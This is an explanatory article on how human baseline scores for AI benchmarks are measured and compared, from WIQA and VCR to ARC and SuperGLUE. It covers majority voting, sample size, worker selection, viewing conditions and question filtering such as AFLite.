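The first three numbers in the table's "human" column are Krippendorff's alpha values, multiplied by 100, for the workers who built the dataset. The fourth is the accuracy of the three people who answered WIQA's 100 questions, so the average of 81.6 mixes two different measures. Alpha is normally lower than the plain rate of agreement, which can itself be lower than accuracy, so human accuracy on the first three choices was probably higher than the column suggests. The table shows QUARTET about level with people at finding the second sentence and eight points behind overall, but the real gaps are probably larger.

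QUARTET's scores also include questions that have nothing to explain. The answer to 41.8% of the test questions is "no effect", and a system gets all four choices right on these by recognising this. QUARTET did so 95.3% of the time. On the remaining questions, it must have found the first sentence only about 51% of the time and the second about 45% of the time. The workers marked these sentences while building the graphs, so their agreement figures presumably cover only questions that have an explanation. On that basis, QUARTET was well behind people on both sentences.

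The marking was also strict because the answer key has only one explanation for each question. Rajagopal and colleagues judged 22% of QUARTET's "wrong" explanations to be reasonable. People would lose marks for such explanations too, and the low agreement on the second sentence fits this, since neighbouring steps in a process often have similar effects.

ProPara has its own explanation task, described in *Everything Happens for a Reason* (Dalvi Mishra, Tandon and colleagues, 2019). The task is to identify which later step each step makes possible, and through what change. For example, water has to reach the leaf before it can become part of the mixture. A simple program drafted the answer key by assuming that when a step changes something, the next step that mentions it depends on that change. People then checked the test set and corrected about 15% of the links between steps.

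The test set has 2,814 elements to predict, and the best system, XPAD, scored an F1 of 43.0. The paper gives no human score. The program that drafted the answer key scored about 85 against the corrected version, but it started from the correct grid, so its score doesn't show how well a person reading the text would do. The key also has no entries for the roughly 45% of sentences that don't create, destroy or move anything, so a person who explained the purpose of one of those would get no credit.

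### Grading explanations in free text

Free-text answers are harder to grade than ProPara's fixed grid. *A Dataset for Tracking Entities in Open Domain Procedural Text* (Tandon, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenPI, which drops the grid and lets the answer mention any change. For example, one step in a set of instructions is to rub half a potato on a foggy car window. The answer key includes the window going from fogged to partially clear and from smooth to sticky.

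The researchers match each change a system writes with the most similar one in the answer key, and measure the similarity by exact match or by one of several measures of shared words. The same answers from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, scored 4.3 with exact matching, 16.1 with BLEU and 32.4 with ROUGE, two measures of word overlap. Exact matching gives no credit for an answer that means the same thing as the key but uses different words. In one case, the key described a *boat* that was rocking and then steadied, while the model described a *craft* that was wobbling and then steady.

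When the researchers graded about 200 items by hand, the scores were roughly 10% higher than with BLEU, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. BLEU was therefore good enough to compare models with each other, but it doesn't show how far they are from people, because no human answers were graded the same way. The paper's 91.5% for human-judged "coverage" measures how complete the answer key is, since a judge who looked for missing changes added only 8.5%. Some workers also saw pictures of each step, which led them to list more changes, while GPT-2 had only the text. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *OpenPI2.0*, later standardised the names of the things and their properties because the free-form wording had made models hard to evaluate.

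People could also judge the explanations directly, as *WikiWhy* does for cause-and-effect explanations in 11 topic areas. Human judges can accept a good answer that is worded unexpectedly. To produce a human baseline, they would also have to grade explanations written by people, ideally without knowing which ones a model wrote.

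## How are human scores for image questions obtained?

A person answering a question about an image has to see the relevant detail before reasoning about it. The human score therefore depends on everything that affects scores on text tests, and also on how long people look, how large the image is on their screen and whether they already know the question. Papers on image benchmarks seldom report these viewing conditions.

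### VCR's film stills

VCR has about 290,000 questions on 110,000 frames from film clips. It uses films because a single frame often shows a complicated situation that people can understand without the rest of the scene. An object detector marked the people and things in each frame, and a filter removed dull frames, such as ones where two people aren't doing anything.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then wrote one to three questions about each frame, each with the correct answer and a rationale, a sentence or two explaining why the answer is right. They referred to people by number to make clear who they meant. In one frame, person1 is pointing a gun at person2, and the question asks why. The right answer is that person1 and person3 are robbing the bank and person2 is the bank manager. One wrong answer is that person2 is person1's daughter and person1 wants to protect her. The right rationale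 mentions what looks like a bank vault in the background, where person3 is waiting for someone to open it. One wrong rationale is that robbers sometimes hold their guns in the air to get attention, which is also about robberies but doesn't explain the answer.

About 38% of the questions ask why or how, and 13% ask what came before or comes next. The question writers could read captions describing the film clip, which helped them with the second kind. Models get only the frame and the detector's labels. *From Recognition to Cognition* doesn't mention captions for the people who later answered the questions, so they probably had only the frame too.

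As with PIQA, the quality controls favoured questions that people find easy. Writers had to pass an exam, and the instructions discouraged far-fetched answers. Writers rated each of their answers as likely, possible or unlikely, but the researchers did not use the ratings because people agreed on the answers often enough without them. The wrong options are right answers to other questions, and the researchers adjusted how they chose these options until people scored about 90%.

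### Two groups of five people

To get the human scores, the researchers had five Mechanical Turk workers answer 200 test questions. Five other workers saw the same questions with the right answers and chose the rationales. Both scores are based on majority votes.

| Step | Chance (%) | Human (%) | R2C (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the answer | 25 | 91.0 | 65.1 | 25.9 |
| Choose the rationale, given the right answer | 25 | 93.0 | 67.3 | 25.7 |
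| Both | 6.25 | 85.0 | 44.0 | 41.0 |

No one person did both steps, so the 85.0% combines two groups' votes. The first group's vote was wrong on 18 questions and the second group's on 14. At least one vote was wrong on 30 questions, so both were wrong on only two, about as many as unrelated mistakes would produce. If the same people had done both steps, their mistakes would probably have been related, because anyone who chose the right answer unaided had probably understood the scene and would find the rationale easier. With the same scores on each step, the combined score could then have been as high as 91.0%.

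The comparison with R2C is still fair on this point, because the researchers trained it separately for the two steps and also gave it the right answer before it chose a rationale. The human and model scores both come from the test set, unlike on PIQA.

The main weakness is the small sample of 200 questions, 0.8% of the 25,263 in the test set. The margin of error is about ±4 points for the 91.0% score and ±5 for the 85.0% score. These margins hardly mattered in 2018, when the gap was 41 points, but they are too wide to show whether a model at 82% is behind people. The researchers report neither the workers' individual scores nor any time limit. Workers presumably saw the question and the frame together and took as long as they liked.

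### Images that don't make sense

*Breaking Common Sense* (Bitton-Guetta, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) introduced WHOOPS!, a set of 500 generated images that each defy common sense, such as Einstein holding a smartphone or a candle burning in a sealed bottle. WHOOPS! has two human scores, one for spotting that an image is weird and one for explaining why.

For the first, the researchers paired 100 of the weird images with normal versions, such as Einstein holding a notebook. Three people labelled each image "weird" or "normal", and their majority vote was right 92% of the time. The best model, which the researchers had fine-tuned, scored 73%, while random guessing would score 50%.

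All three people agreed on 70% of the images and split two to one on the other 30%. From this we can estimate roughly how accurate each person was on average. Single-person accuracy was about 87% if every wrong majority vote came from a split, and 82% if every wrong vote was unanimous. Taking the majority vote therefore added between 5 and 10 points to single-person accuracy.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2025) reuses the 92% for 102 pairs of images and treats it as evidence of a clear consensus about what is weird. Agreement between people was less impressive, since any two of the three gave the same label 80% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.6 if they used the two labels equally often. The designers had also made the images easier for people by showing each one to three others and reworking any whose oddity wasn't clear.

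The second score, for explanations, is a kind of human baseline that WIQA and ProPara lack. Workers wrote one-sentence explanations of what is strange about each image. Other workers then saw an image with a mix of human and model explanations and marked the correct ones. Three people judged each explanation and had to reject any that didn't give a reason. "An old man cannot skateboard" therefore failed, while an explanation that thorns would cut a bride's arms passed.

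Human explanations passed 95% of the time, compared with 33% for the best system that worked from the image alone. That system used one model to describe the image in words and another, OpenAI's GPT-3, to explain what was odd about the description. GPT-3 passed 68% of the time when a person wrote the description, so 35 points of the 62-point gap came from poor image descriptions and the other 27 from poor explanations.

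To take part, the writers needed more than 5,000 approved tasks on Mechanical Turk and a 98% approval rate, and they had to pass a five-example test. Their instructions included a worked example. The 95% score is therefore closer to what careful, practised workers can do than to what an average person would write.

### Clues and guesses

In *The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes*, Hessel, Hwang and colleagues (2022) tested a different skill, drawing a likely conclusion from a visible clue. For example, if people are wearing nametags, they probably don't know each other. The dataset, Sherlock, covers 103,000 images, including 22,000 VCR frames.

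One of its tasks is to match several conclusions about an image to the parts of the image they came from. One person did this for 101 images and scored 92.3%, compared with 87.2% for the best model and 30.0% for random matching. With one person and 101 images, a five-point gap is weak evidence that people are better, since another person could easily have scored a few points higher or lower. The same row of the results table, labelled "Human + (Upper Bound)", also contains 96.2 in brackets. That figure is for a harder version of the task, in which a program proposes the image regions. It is the percentage of cases in which at least one proposed region is close enough to be correct, not a human score.

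In a second task, which has no right answers, crowdworkers rated ten possible conclusions for each image from 1 (irrelevant or wrong) to 3 (probably true and well supported). Each conclusion received two ratings. A model gets a point whenever it puts two conclusions in the same order as a human rater. Hessel and colleagues subtract 50 from the percentage and double it, so that random ordering scores zero. On this scale people scored 42.3 and the best model 27.1. Without the rescaling, the scores are about 71% and 64%, a gap of only about eight points.

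The human score measures agreement between raters, and the three-point scale probably lowers it. A rater often gives two conclusions the same rating, and a random tie-break then decides their order. A model's scores are finer and rarely tie. A model that learned the average opinion of many raters could score above 42.3 without being a better judge than people.

Answers that people wrote for a dataset don't always make a suitable human baseline. For *VisualCOMET* (2020), workers looked at 59,000 VCR frames and wrote what had probably happened before, what would happen next and what the people in the frame intended. The workers who wrote about the past and future also saw short, fast-forwarded clips from before and after the frame, so that they wouldn't write trivial truths, such as that person1 must have been born. Models never get the clips, so a fair human baseline would need people who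 had seen only the frame.

### What benchmark papers leave out

Kang and colleagues at Caltech examined how often benchmark papers describe such conditions. They reviewed the 101 image-question benchmarks included in January 2026 in VLMEvalKit, a toolkit for testing models. A language model located the relevant passages, and one of the researchers checked every entry.

Besides the 52 papers with no human baseline, 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part. That leaves at most 21 papers with both a score and a number of people. Only one paper stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Of the 47 human scores, 40 were above 70%. Kang and colleagues point out that the missing details don't mean the original studies were careless. But without knowing a test's conditions, other researchers can't repeat it or judge whether a model was tested under similar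 ones.

### Four ways of looking at the same image

To measure how much the conditions matter, Kang and colleagues took 96 questions from each of ten benchmarks. Many of these questions concern what is visible, such as which way a dog is facing, and need less common sense than VCR's questions do. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds, generally too short to move one's eyes, or for as long as they wanted. They saw the question either only after the image or both before and after it. A patterned image followed each picture to erase any lingering impression of it.

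The main group was 100 people recruited through Prolific, who answered 240 questions each. They held a credit card up to the screen and resized a box to match it, which let the software show images at the same physical size on every monitor. Another 20 people took the test in a laboratory with a chin rest, and 33 more took a version with the benchmarks' original answer options. The 153 people completed 35,136 trials in total. The table gives the main group's average accuracy, how often everyone who saw a question in a given condition chose the same answer, and how many of the 20 models tested scored higher than people.

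| Condition | Time with image | Question first seen | Human accuracy (%) | Unanimous answers (%) | Models above people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | After image | 66.9 | 21.6 | 13 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Before image | 68.7 | 24.2 | 13 |
| Free viewing | Unlimited | After image | 75.8 | 34.6 | 7 |
| Guided search | Unlimited | Before image | 81.0 | 44.8 | 6 |

Extra time raised accuracy by 8.8 points when people didn't know the question in advance. Knowing the question added another 5.2 points if they had unlimited time, but only 1.8 if they had an 80-millisecond glimpse, presumably because that is too short to search for anything. Image size mattered much less, with a difference of only 2.7 points between images 2.5 and 6.7 inches wide.

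Human scores after a glimpse and after guided search differed by 14 points overall, by 24.4 on RealWorldQA, a benchmark of practical questions about photographs, and by 6.7 on SugarCrepe, which asks people to choose between similar captions. Seven models therefore scored above people in one condition and below them in the other, and most papers don't mention which condition they used.

The 81.0% is also a single-person accuracy, unlike the majority votes for VCR and WHOOPS!, but the published counts allow a rough estimate of a majority vote's score. The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 93.5%, so it missed about 62 of the 960 questions. Most people in the guided search condition answered 28 of these correctly, which leaves about 34 that both the model and the majority missed. The majority also missed between 32 and 71 questions that the model got right. In total, the majority missed between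 66 and 105 questions, so a vote would have scored between 89% and 93%, counting ties as correct. Six models beat the average individual, but only Gemini-3.8-Flash would have beaten the majority vote.

### Published scores against new ones

Three of the ten benchmarks had a published human score. Kang and colleagues' own scores are much lower on two of those three, even under guided search.

| Benchmark | Published (%) | Glimpse | Cued glimpse | Free viewing | Guided search |
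|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 95.7 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 75.2 | 82.5 |
| Winoground | 89.5 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 81.7 | 87.5 |
| V* | 98.95 | 48.0 | 47.8 | 51.7 | 60.6 |

Kang and colleagues call these comparisons approximate. The published scores cover each benchmark's full set of questions with its original answer options, while their own cover 96 questions each, with two options and a fixed image size. They add that the original scores were meant only to show that people could do the tasks.

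Winoground tests whether people can match images with captions that use the same words in different orders. The scores on it are two points apart, a difference that could easily arise by chance in a sample of 96 questions.

V* asks about small details in large images, which people probably couldn't make out on pictures at most 6.7 inches wide. In the first three conditions they were more or less guessing, and even with guided search they scored only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect. The 60.6% is a fair estimate of what people can do with that display, but a poor guide to whether they could answer the questions if they could see the details. The published 98.95% is probably better for that.

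The difference on MMVP is harder to interpret because the published human score is ambiguous. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced the benchmark, which has 150 pairs of images that look alike to CLIP, the image-reading component of many models. Each pair comes with two questions, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so random guessing scores 25%. The paper states the same rule for its human study, but then describes the human score of 95.7% as the average share of *questions* that people answered correctly. Kang and colleagues treat it as the score for pairs.

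If the 95.7% refers to single questions, it is 13 points above the new score of 82.5%, which also counts single questions. The original comparison would then be slightly unfair to the models, which had to get both questions in a pair right. If people's mistakes were independent, they would have scored about 92% on pairs, and the reported gap of more than 50 points to GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model of 2023, would shrink by about four points. If the 95.7% refers to pairs, the equivalent new score would be about 68%, again assuming independent mistakes, and the two studies would differ by about 28 points.

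### The recommended protocol

Kang and colleagues recommend four things to anyone who wants to compare models with people on image questions:

- **Use guided search as the standard.** People should see the question first and then look at the image for as long as they like. This is the closest of the four conditions to how models take these tests, and it produced the most agreement between people.
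- **Give people and models the same task**, with the same questions, answer options and scoring.
- **Control what people can see.** If a benchmark depends on fine detail, let people zoom in or view the image at full resolution. Otherwise, label the human score as limited by the display.
- **Report the conditions**, including the viewing time, question order, image size and resolution, viewing distance, answer format, number of people per question and how much they agreed.

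The evidence for the second recommendation comes from the 33 people who answered questions with their original options. They saw 192 questions from the four benchmarks where most questions originally had more than two options. Under guided search they scored 57.8%, compared with 73.6% for the people who saw the same questions with two options. Much of this drop comes from the lower chance level of about 25%. When scores are rescaled so that chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, people reached 47% with two options and 44% with the original ones. The difference between a glimpse and guided search was also similar, at 14.4 points with two options and 16.7 with the original ones.

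HumanVQA doesn't yet meet the third recommendation, because nobody in the study could zoom in. By its own standard, the V* score should be labeled "display-limited", and Kang and colleagues list a zoom condition as future work. The recommendations also don't specify whether to average people's scores or take a vote, although on these 960 questions that choice changes the human score by roughly 8 to 12 points, nearly as much as going from a glimpse to guided search.

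## How much does the human score depend on who answers and how answers are combined?

The human score depends heavily on who answers and how their answers are combined. One group's answers to the same puzzles can give a score of 48% or 99%. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave 946 crowdworkers puzzles from the 400-puzzle evaluation set of ARC. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. About ten people tried each puzzle. On average, 47.8% of them solved it on the first attempt and 64.2% within three attempts, but for 98.8% of the puzzles, at least one person found the solution.

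ARC is useful here because researchers have measured human performance on it in several ways, whereas PIQA, WIQA and VCR each have scores from a single protocol. It isn't a commonsense test, although it requires only basic ideas such as objects and counting.

### What a vote adds

Suppose that five people answer a two-option question, and that each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are right:

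$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942$$

A majority vote can score higher than any of the people voting. If three people each answer 80% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, the majority is right 3(0.8)²(0.2) + (0.8)³ ≈ 90% of the time. With five such people, the majority is right 10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 94% of the time. The 10 and the 5 count the ways to pick which three or which four people are right.

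A human score that combines several people's votes, such as PIQA's 95%, may be well above what a typical person would get, yet researchers usually compare it with a single answer per question from a model.

On a two-option question, voting helps only when each person is right more than half the time. If five people are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right 32% of the time.

### Why real votes add less

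People tend to misread the same questions. Suppose each person is right 85% of the time on 90% of the questions, but only 35% of the time on the other 10%, which have misleading wording. Each person then averages 80%. A majority vote of five people would get 97% of the ordinary questions and 24% of the misleading ones right, or 90% overall, compared with 94% if each person were right 80% of the time on every question. A thousand voters would also score 90%, because they would get every ordinary question right and every misleading one wrong.

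In an extreme case, combining people's answers didn't improve the score at all. Declerck and colleagues asked 25 people at a language technology conference about six items from WiC, a SuperGLUE test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The answer key treats "fall" as having the same meaning in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", but 17 of the 24 people who answered that item disagreed. Across the six items, individual answers matched the key 52% of the time, and the majority answer matched it on three. Six debatable items are weak evidence about WiC as a whole, where people scored 80%.

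On SWAG, combining five workers' votes scored about five points higher than using one worker, a much smaller gain than would be possible if their mistakes were independent. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) found a similar limit for people marking objects in aerial images. A majority vote of independent annotators did better than one annotator followed by two rounds of checking, but even groups missed objects hidden by shading or low contrast.

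Researchers can compare people and models more fairly by pooling answers on both sides or on neither. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), individual models generally agreed more with the majority of three human coders than with individual coders. A majority vote across models also agreed more with individual people than the average model did. Some systems already pool their own answers by voting. For example, a GPT-4o system that LeGris and colleagues compared with people generated about 8,000 candidate programs and chose its three submitted answers by vote.

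Another solution is to report the human score at several group sizes. *Ex Machina* (2016), a study of personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, used groups of different sizes to predict the pooled judgment of ten other people. The model did about as well as a group of three. On SWAG, BERT scored between three workers and five. Its score was above the expert's 85.0% and below the 88% from five workers.

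### How far a small sample can mislead

Most human scores come from a sample of the questions, and a different sample would have given a different score. A common way to calculate the plausible range, called the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *p* is the score, *n* is the number of questions and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% range. A score of 91% on 200 questions is compatible with roughly 86% to 94%, and a score of 96% on 100 questions with roughly 90% to 98%. Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many questions.

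An earlier study put human accuracy on ARC at 83.8% using 40 of the training puzzles, but when LeGris and colleagues tested all 400, the average was 76.2%. The small sample probably explains only part of the drop. Success rates varied enough between puzzles that the average for a random 40 would typically be off by about three points, but it would be off by seven or more only about 4% of the time. The original 40 were only partly random and the participants were different, which probably also explains some of the drop.

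Asking more people the same questions reduces the effect of individual slips, but it doesn't make the questions more representative. If *k* people answer each of *n* questions, their average score is about as precise as one person's answers to this many separate questions:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ measures how much people's mistakes overlap. If everyone misses exactly the same questions, ρ is 1, and five people answering the same 100 questions tell us no more than one person would. If their mistakes are unrelated, ρ is 0, and their 500 answers tell us as much as answers to 500 separate questions.

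On WIQA, the three people's 11 mistakes seem to have overlapped only a little (ρ of about 0.15). Their 300 answers are therefore about as informative as 230 independent ones, which narrows the range for the 96.33% score to about 93% to 98%. That range doesn't account for the choice of people, and three unusually careful people would score too high however many questions they answered.

A majority vote turns several answers into one, so a voted score on 100 questions is only as precise as 100 answers. For most of its tests, SuperGLUE had five workers answer the same 100 questions, for 500 answers per test. A voted score of 90% is then consistent with a true score of about 83% to 94%. If each worker had answered a different set of 100 questions, a single-person accuracy of 90% would have been consistent with a true accuracy of about 87% to 92%.

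### The human scores for SuperGLUE and SQuAD

Declerck and colleagues documented how much these choices vary, even within one benchmark. They compared the human scores for SuperGLUE's ten tests with those for two versions of SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

| Test | Questions people answered | How researchers combined the answers | Who could take part | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
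| WiC | 300 of 1,400 | Average of individual scores | Non-lexicographers | Not given |
| MultiRC | All 166 | Vote of four | Native speakers | Not given |
| RTE | 500 of 3,000 | Vote of five | Workers with at least 65% in training | $17 |
| ReCoRD | All 10,000 | Not given | Workers with 95% approval on at least 50 tasks | $3.60 |
| Six other SuperGLUE tests | 100 each (146 for one test) | Vote of five | Workers at or above the median in training | $23.75 |
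| SQuAD 1.1 | Development and test sets | One answer compared with the others | Not given | $9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Number not given | Vote of about five | Not given | $10.50 |

On seven of the ten SuperGLUE tests, people answered only part of the test set, while the models answered all of it. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 of the 3,245 questions and scored 89.0%. Their score on the full set could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 94%, so the best of the five leading models, at 92.4%, may not be better than people. On RTE, where people answered 500 questions, the range is only about 91% to 95%, and the best model's 96.0% is just above it.

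Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may have lowered the human scores, and single out ReCoRD, which paid $3.60 an hour. This is plausible, but we can't confirm it from the table because the tests also differ in questions, workers and scoring. Models also beat people on BoolQ, where workers earned $23.75 an hour. The SQuAD scores are a clearer example of a protocol that put people at a disadvantage. For SQuAD 1.1, the researchers graded one person's answer against other people's answers, which probably underestimates human performance.

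The original papers often omit how many people took part, their backgrounds and the instructions they received. Declerck and colleagues ask researchers to publish each person's answers so that others can recalculate the human score in other ways. They concluded in 2023 that claims of superhuman language understanding weren't adequately supported. They also said they couldn't show that people were still better, because nobody had run the comparison under the right conditions.

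### Skill, practice and effort

Human scores can be higher when experts answer. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured human performance on GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. One GLUE test asks whether a sentence is grammatical. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, five-person votes by crowdworkers scored 66.4, while votes by linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 71.3. The two groups answered different samples of questions, so the real effect of expertise could be somewhat larger or smaller.

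Practice mattered more on a test that asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The workers had 20 practice examples and scored 80.4%, while BERT learned from 364,000 examples and scored 89.3%. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on 1,000 examples, it scored 77.8%, below the workers. Much of BERT's lead therefore came from learning this dataset's criteria for when two questions mean the same thing, which are hard to convey in short instructions.

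Researchers also screen workers, some more strictly than others. Nangia and Bowman set a low bar of 65%, because workers could change their practice answers after seeing the correct ones. *SuperGLUE* (2019) admitted only workers who scored at or above the median in training, which removes up to half of them. If workers' true accuracy had a standard deviation of five points, perfectly selecting the better half would raise the average by about four points. But workers practised on only 30 questions, so some passed or failed by luck, and the gain would be between two and three points.

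Occupation and hobbies may be poor criteria for screening participants. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people on candidate puzzles for a harder version of ARC. They found no clear relationship between people's performance and their occupation, programming skill, mathematical background or puzzle experience.

The score also depends on how a study counts people who quit. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, 242 of the 946 people who received evaluation puzzles left before finishing. The average of 64.2% would have been 55.9% if those 242 had failed all their remaining puzzles and 68.9% if they had solved them all. Neither extreme is likely, but a study that drops people who quit may be measuring the more persistent ones.

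Paying people for correct answers seems to help a little. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering questions alone and with AI help, ran one pilot with bonuses and one without. Average accuracy on maths questions was higher with bonuses in 19 of 27 comparisons. If bonuses made no difference and the comparisons were independent, accuracy would be higher with bonuses in 19 or more of them about 3% of the time. But the effect was small, and the paper concludes that the results weren't very sensitive to the bonuses.

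Badly designed bonuses can reduce effort. Chollet and colleagues paid people $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. A post on the forum LessWrong, *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, points out that the best way to earn money under this scheme is to skip hard puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, used a similar scheme in its human tests. A few players responded by rushing through the games and abandoning the difficult ones, and the researchers excluded their sessions.

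Time limits matter when they are tight. ARC-AGI-3 players had up to 30 minutes per game, but half of all attempts ended within 7.4 minutes, so the limit probably made little difference. Viewing time made a large difference on image questions in the experiment by Kang and colleagues. Allowing a second try raised the average human score on ARC's evaluation puzzles from 47.8% to 60.2%, but it would be meaningless on PIQA, where each question has only two options.

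Access to tools could change the human score on PIQA, because Bisk and colleagues needed web searches to confirm some of the correct answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, requires developers to state how much time human participants had and what resources they could use. For full marks, developers must also describe how they motivated participants and how long a typical question took. The stated reason is that a poorly motivated group scores too low, which makes the AI look more dangerous than it is.

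### Average people, skilled people or a panel?

Even when researchers describe their protocol fully, they have to choose whom the model should be compared with. There is no standard choice. *VISTA* (2026), which tests an AI system on several games and visual puzzles, relies on human scores from very different groups:

- GameWorld had two computer science graduate students, and *VISTA* uses the novice's score.
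- AI GameStore had 106 people from Prolific, who played each game for two minutes, and *VISTA* uses the median score.
- Baby Vision had 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree.
- ARC-AGI-3 had 486 members of the public.

A panel score is useful because it shows what people can do at all. Chollet and colleagues kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved at least in part, so it is fair to say that people can solve all of ARC-AGI-2. But people solved only 66% of the grids they attempted. The LessWrong post criticizes the leaderboard for listing the human panel at 100% when the average person solves at most about 53% of the puzzles used to rank models. Google's Gemini Deep Think, at 85%, was therefore far ahead of the average person but still behind the panel. Newer models have since scored higher.

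The rule also lets in some very hard puzzles. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least two of nine testers will solve it is about 26%, so such a puzzle could count as solvable by people even though most people can't solve it. Similarly, at least two people have beaten every game in ARC-AGI-3, but in the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, only 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended in a win. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the testers as a "small uncontrolled panel" of about ten people per game.

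ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, switched the benchmark's human baseline from the second-best player to the median player (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026, entry for 14 April). It made the change because a single lucky choice early in a level could set an unreasonably low number of moves. A system's score on a level is calculated by dividing the human number of moves by the system's number and squaring the result. A system that takes 20 moves therefore scores 25% if the second-best player took 10, but would score 56% if the median player took 15. The actual effect on overall scores was small, at about half a point, including the effect of a second change to the scoring.

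Skilled people are the better reference for claims that a system is superhuman. Declerck and colleagues note that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov and its quiz system Watson played two *Jeopardy!* champions, whereas language researchers often settle for a vaguely defined "human baseline". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets an intermediate standard. It asks whether an AI has the abilities that well-educated individuals commonly have, not whether it matches the combined knowledge of all such people.

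Average people are a natural reference because "human-level" normally refers to them, but an average hides how much people differ. In the ARC study, 33.8% of people solved every evaluation puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* therefore proposes reporting the percentage of people that a system outperforms. It avoids using the best person as the main reference because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. The best of 1,000 people will also usually beat the best of ten, even if the two groups are equally able on average.

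Romero and colleagues want to compare AI with the world's population. Each level on their scale is a fixed number of times harder than the one below. If that number is ten, one person in ten can do a level 1 task and one in a hundred can do a level 2 task. Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world, so they use a language model to adjust the results of existing tests for differences in age, schooling and other factors. This could make human scores from different tests comparable, but only if the model's estimates are right. Romero and colleagues could check those estimates only within groups that had already been tested.

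For PIQA and similar tests, the most useful human score is the accuracy of individual ordinary adults who are paying attention, because these tests are based on the premise that such people find the questions easy. A majority vote is more useful for checking the answer key, since an official answer that most people reject may be wrong.

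## How far do the questions themselves create the gap?

Part of a gap can come from how researchers chose the questions, and part from mistakes in the answer key. Choosing questions that people answer correctly and a model gets wrong widens the gap for that model, sometimes by tens of points. Mistakes in the key lower the scores of both careful people and good models, and can raise the score of a model that has learned to repeat them.

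Suppose a team writes 1,000 two-option questions. A model answers 800 correctly and people answer 900, so the gap is 10 points. The questions that people find hard are no harder than average for the model. The team then deletes 500 of the 800 questions the model got right. The model now scores 300 out of 500, or 60%, while people still score 90%, so the gap is 30 points. If the team also deletes 30 of the 50 remaining questions that people got wrong, people score about 96% and the gap grows to about 36 points, although neither the people nor the model has changed.

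The better measure of the gap depends on how the model answered the deleted questions. If it relied on clues such as the style of the correct answer, the original 80% overstated its understanding, and deleting those questions corrects the error. If it could answer them without such clues, the smaller test understates its ability. Benchmarks also commonly delete questions because of how people answered them. WIQA and Humanity's First Exam both dropped questions that people disagreed on or failed.

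### Removing what a simple classifier can predict

Sakaguchi and colleagues devised AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, to build WinoGrande, and Bisk and colleagues used it on PIQA. It works in five steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the questions. For WinoGrande, this was RoBERTa and 6,000 of the 53,000 questions, which the researchers then discarded. For PIQA, it was BERT and 5,000 questions.
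2. Run the model on every remaining question and record its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model.
3. Train a simple linear classifier, which only weighs and adds up those numbers, to pick the right answers on a random part of the questions. Test it on the rest, and repeat this many times with different random parts.
4. Give each question a score, which is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of predictions.
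5. Remove the questions with the highest scores and go back to step 3, until few questions score above a set threshold or the set has shrunk to its target size.

*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) applies a version of AFLite to training data about the order of events, with 20 rounds of classifiers and a threshold of 0.8. If a question is in the test part in eight rounds and the classifiers get it right in seven of them, it scores 0.875 and is removed. If they get it right in five, it scores 0.625 and stays.

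AFLite's linear classifier can't compute how suction lifts an egg yolk, so it must rely on information that is already easy to extract from the embedding. That information could be a quirk of style or a fact that the fine-tuned model has learned. AFLite can't distinguish the two, so it removes the question in either case.

BERT had the lowest score of the three models on PIQA, with 67.1% on the validation questions against 70.9% for GPT, although it generally did better than GPT on other benchmarks. Bisk and colleagues weren't surprised, because they had filtered the questions against BERT. The gap to people was 27.8 points for BERT, 24.0 for GPT and 15.7 for RoBERTa. If BERT would otherwise have matched GPT, the filtering lowered its score by about four points more than it lowered GPT's. How much it lowered all three scores is unknown, because the results table has no scores for the unfiltered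 questions.

### Replacing the wrong answers

Researchers can also keep the question and make the wrong answers harder. For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues had GPT write many wrong endings for each passage. They then split the passages at random into two parts, trained BERT on one part to tell real endings from machine-written ones, and replaced the wrong endings that BERT spotted easily in the other part. They repeated this with a new random split each time until BERT's accuracy stopped falling.

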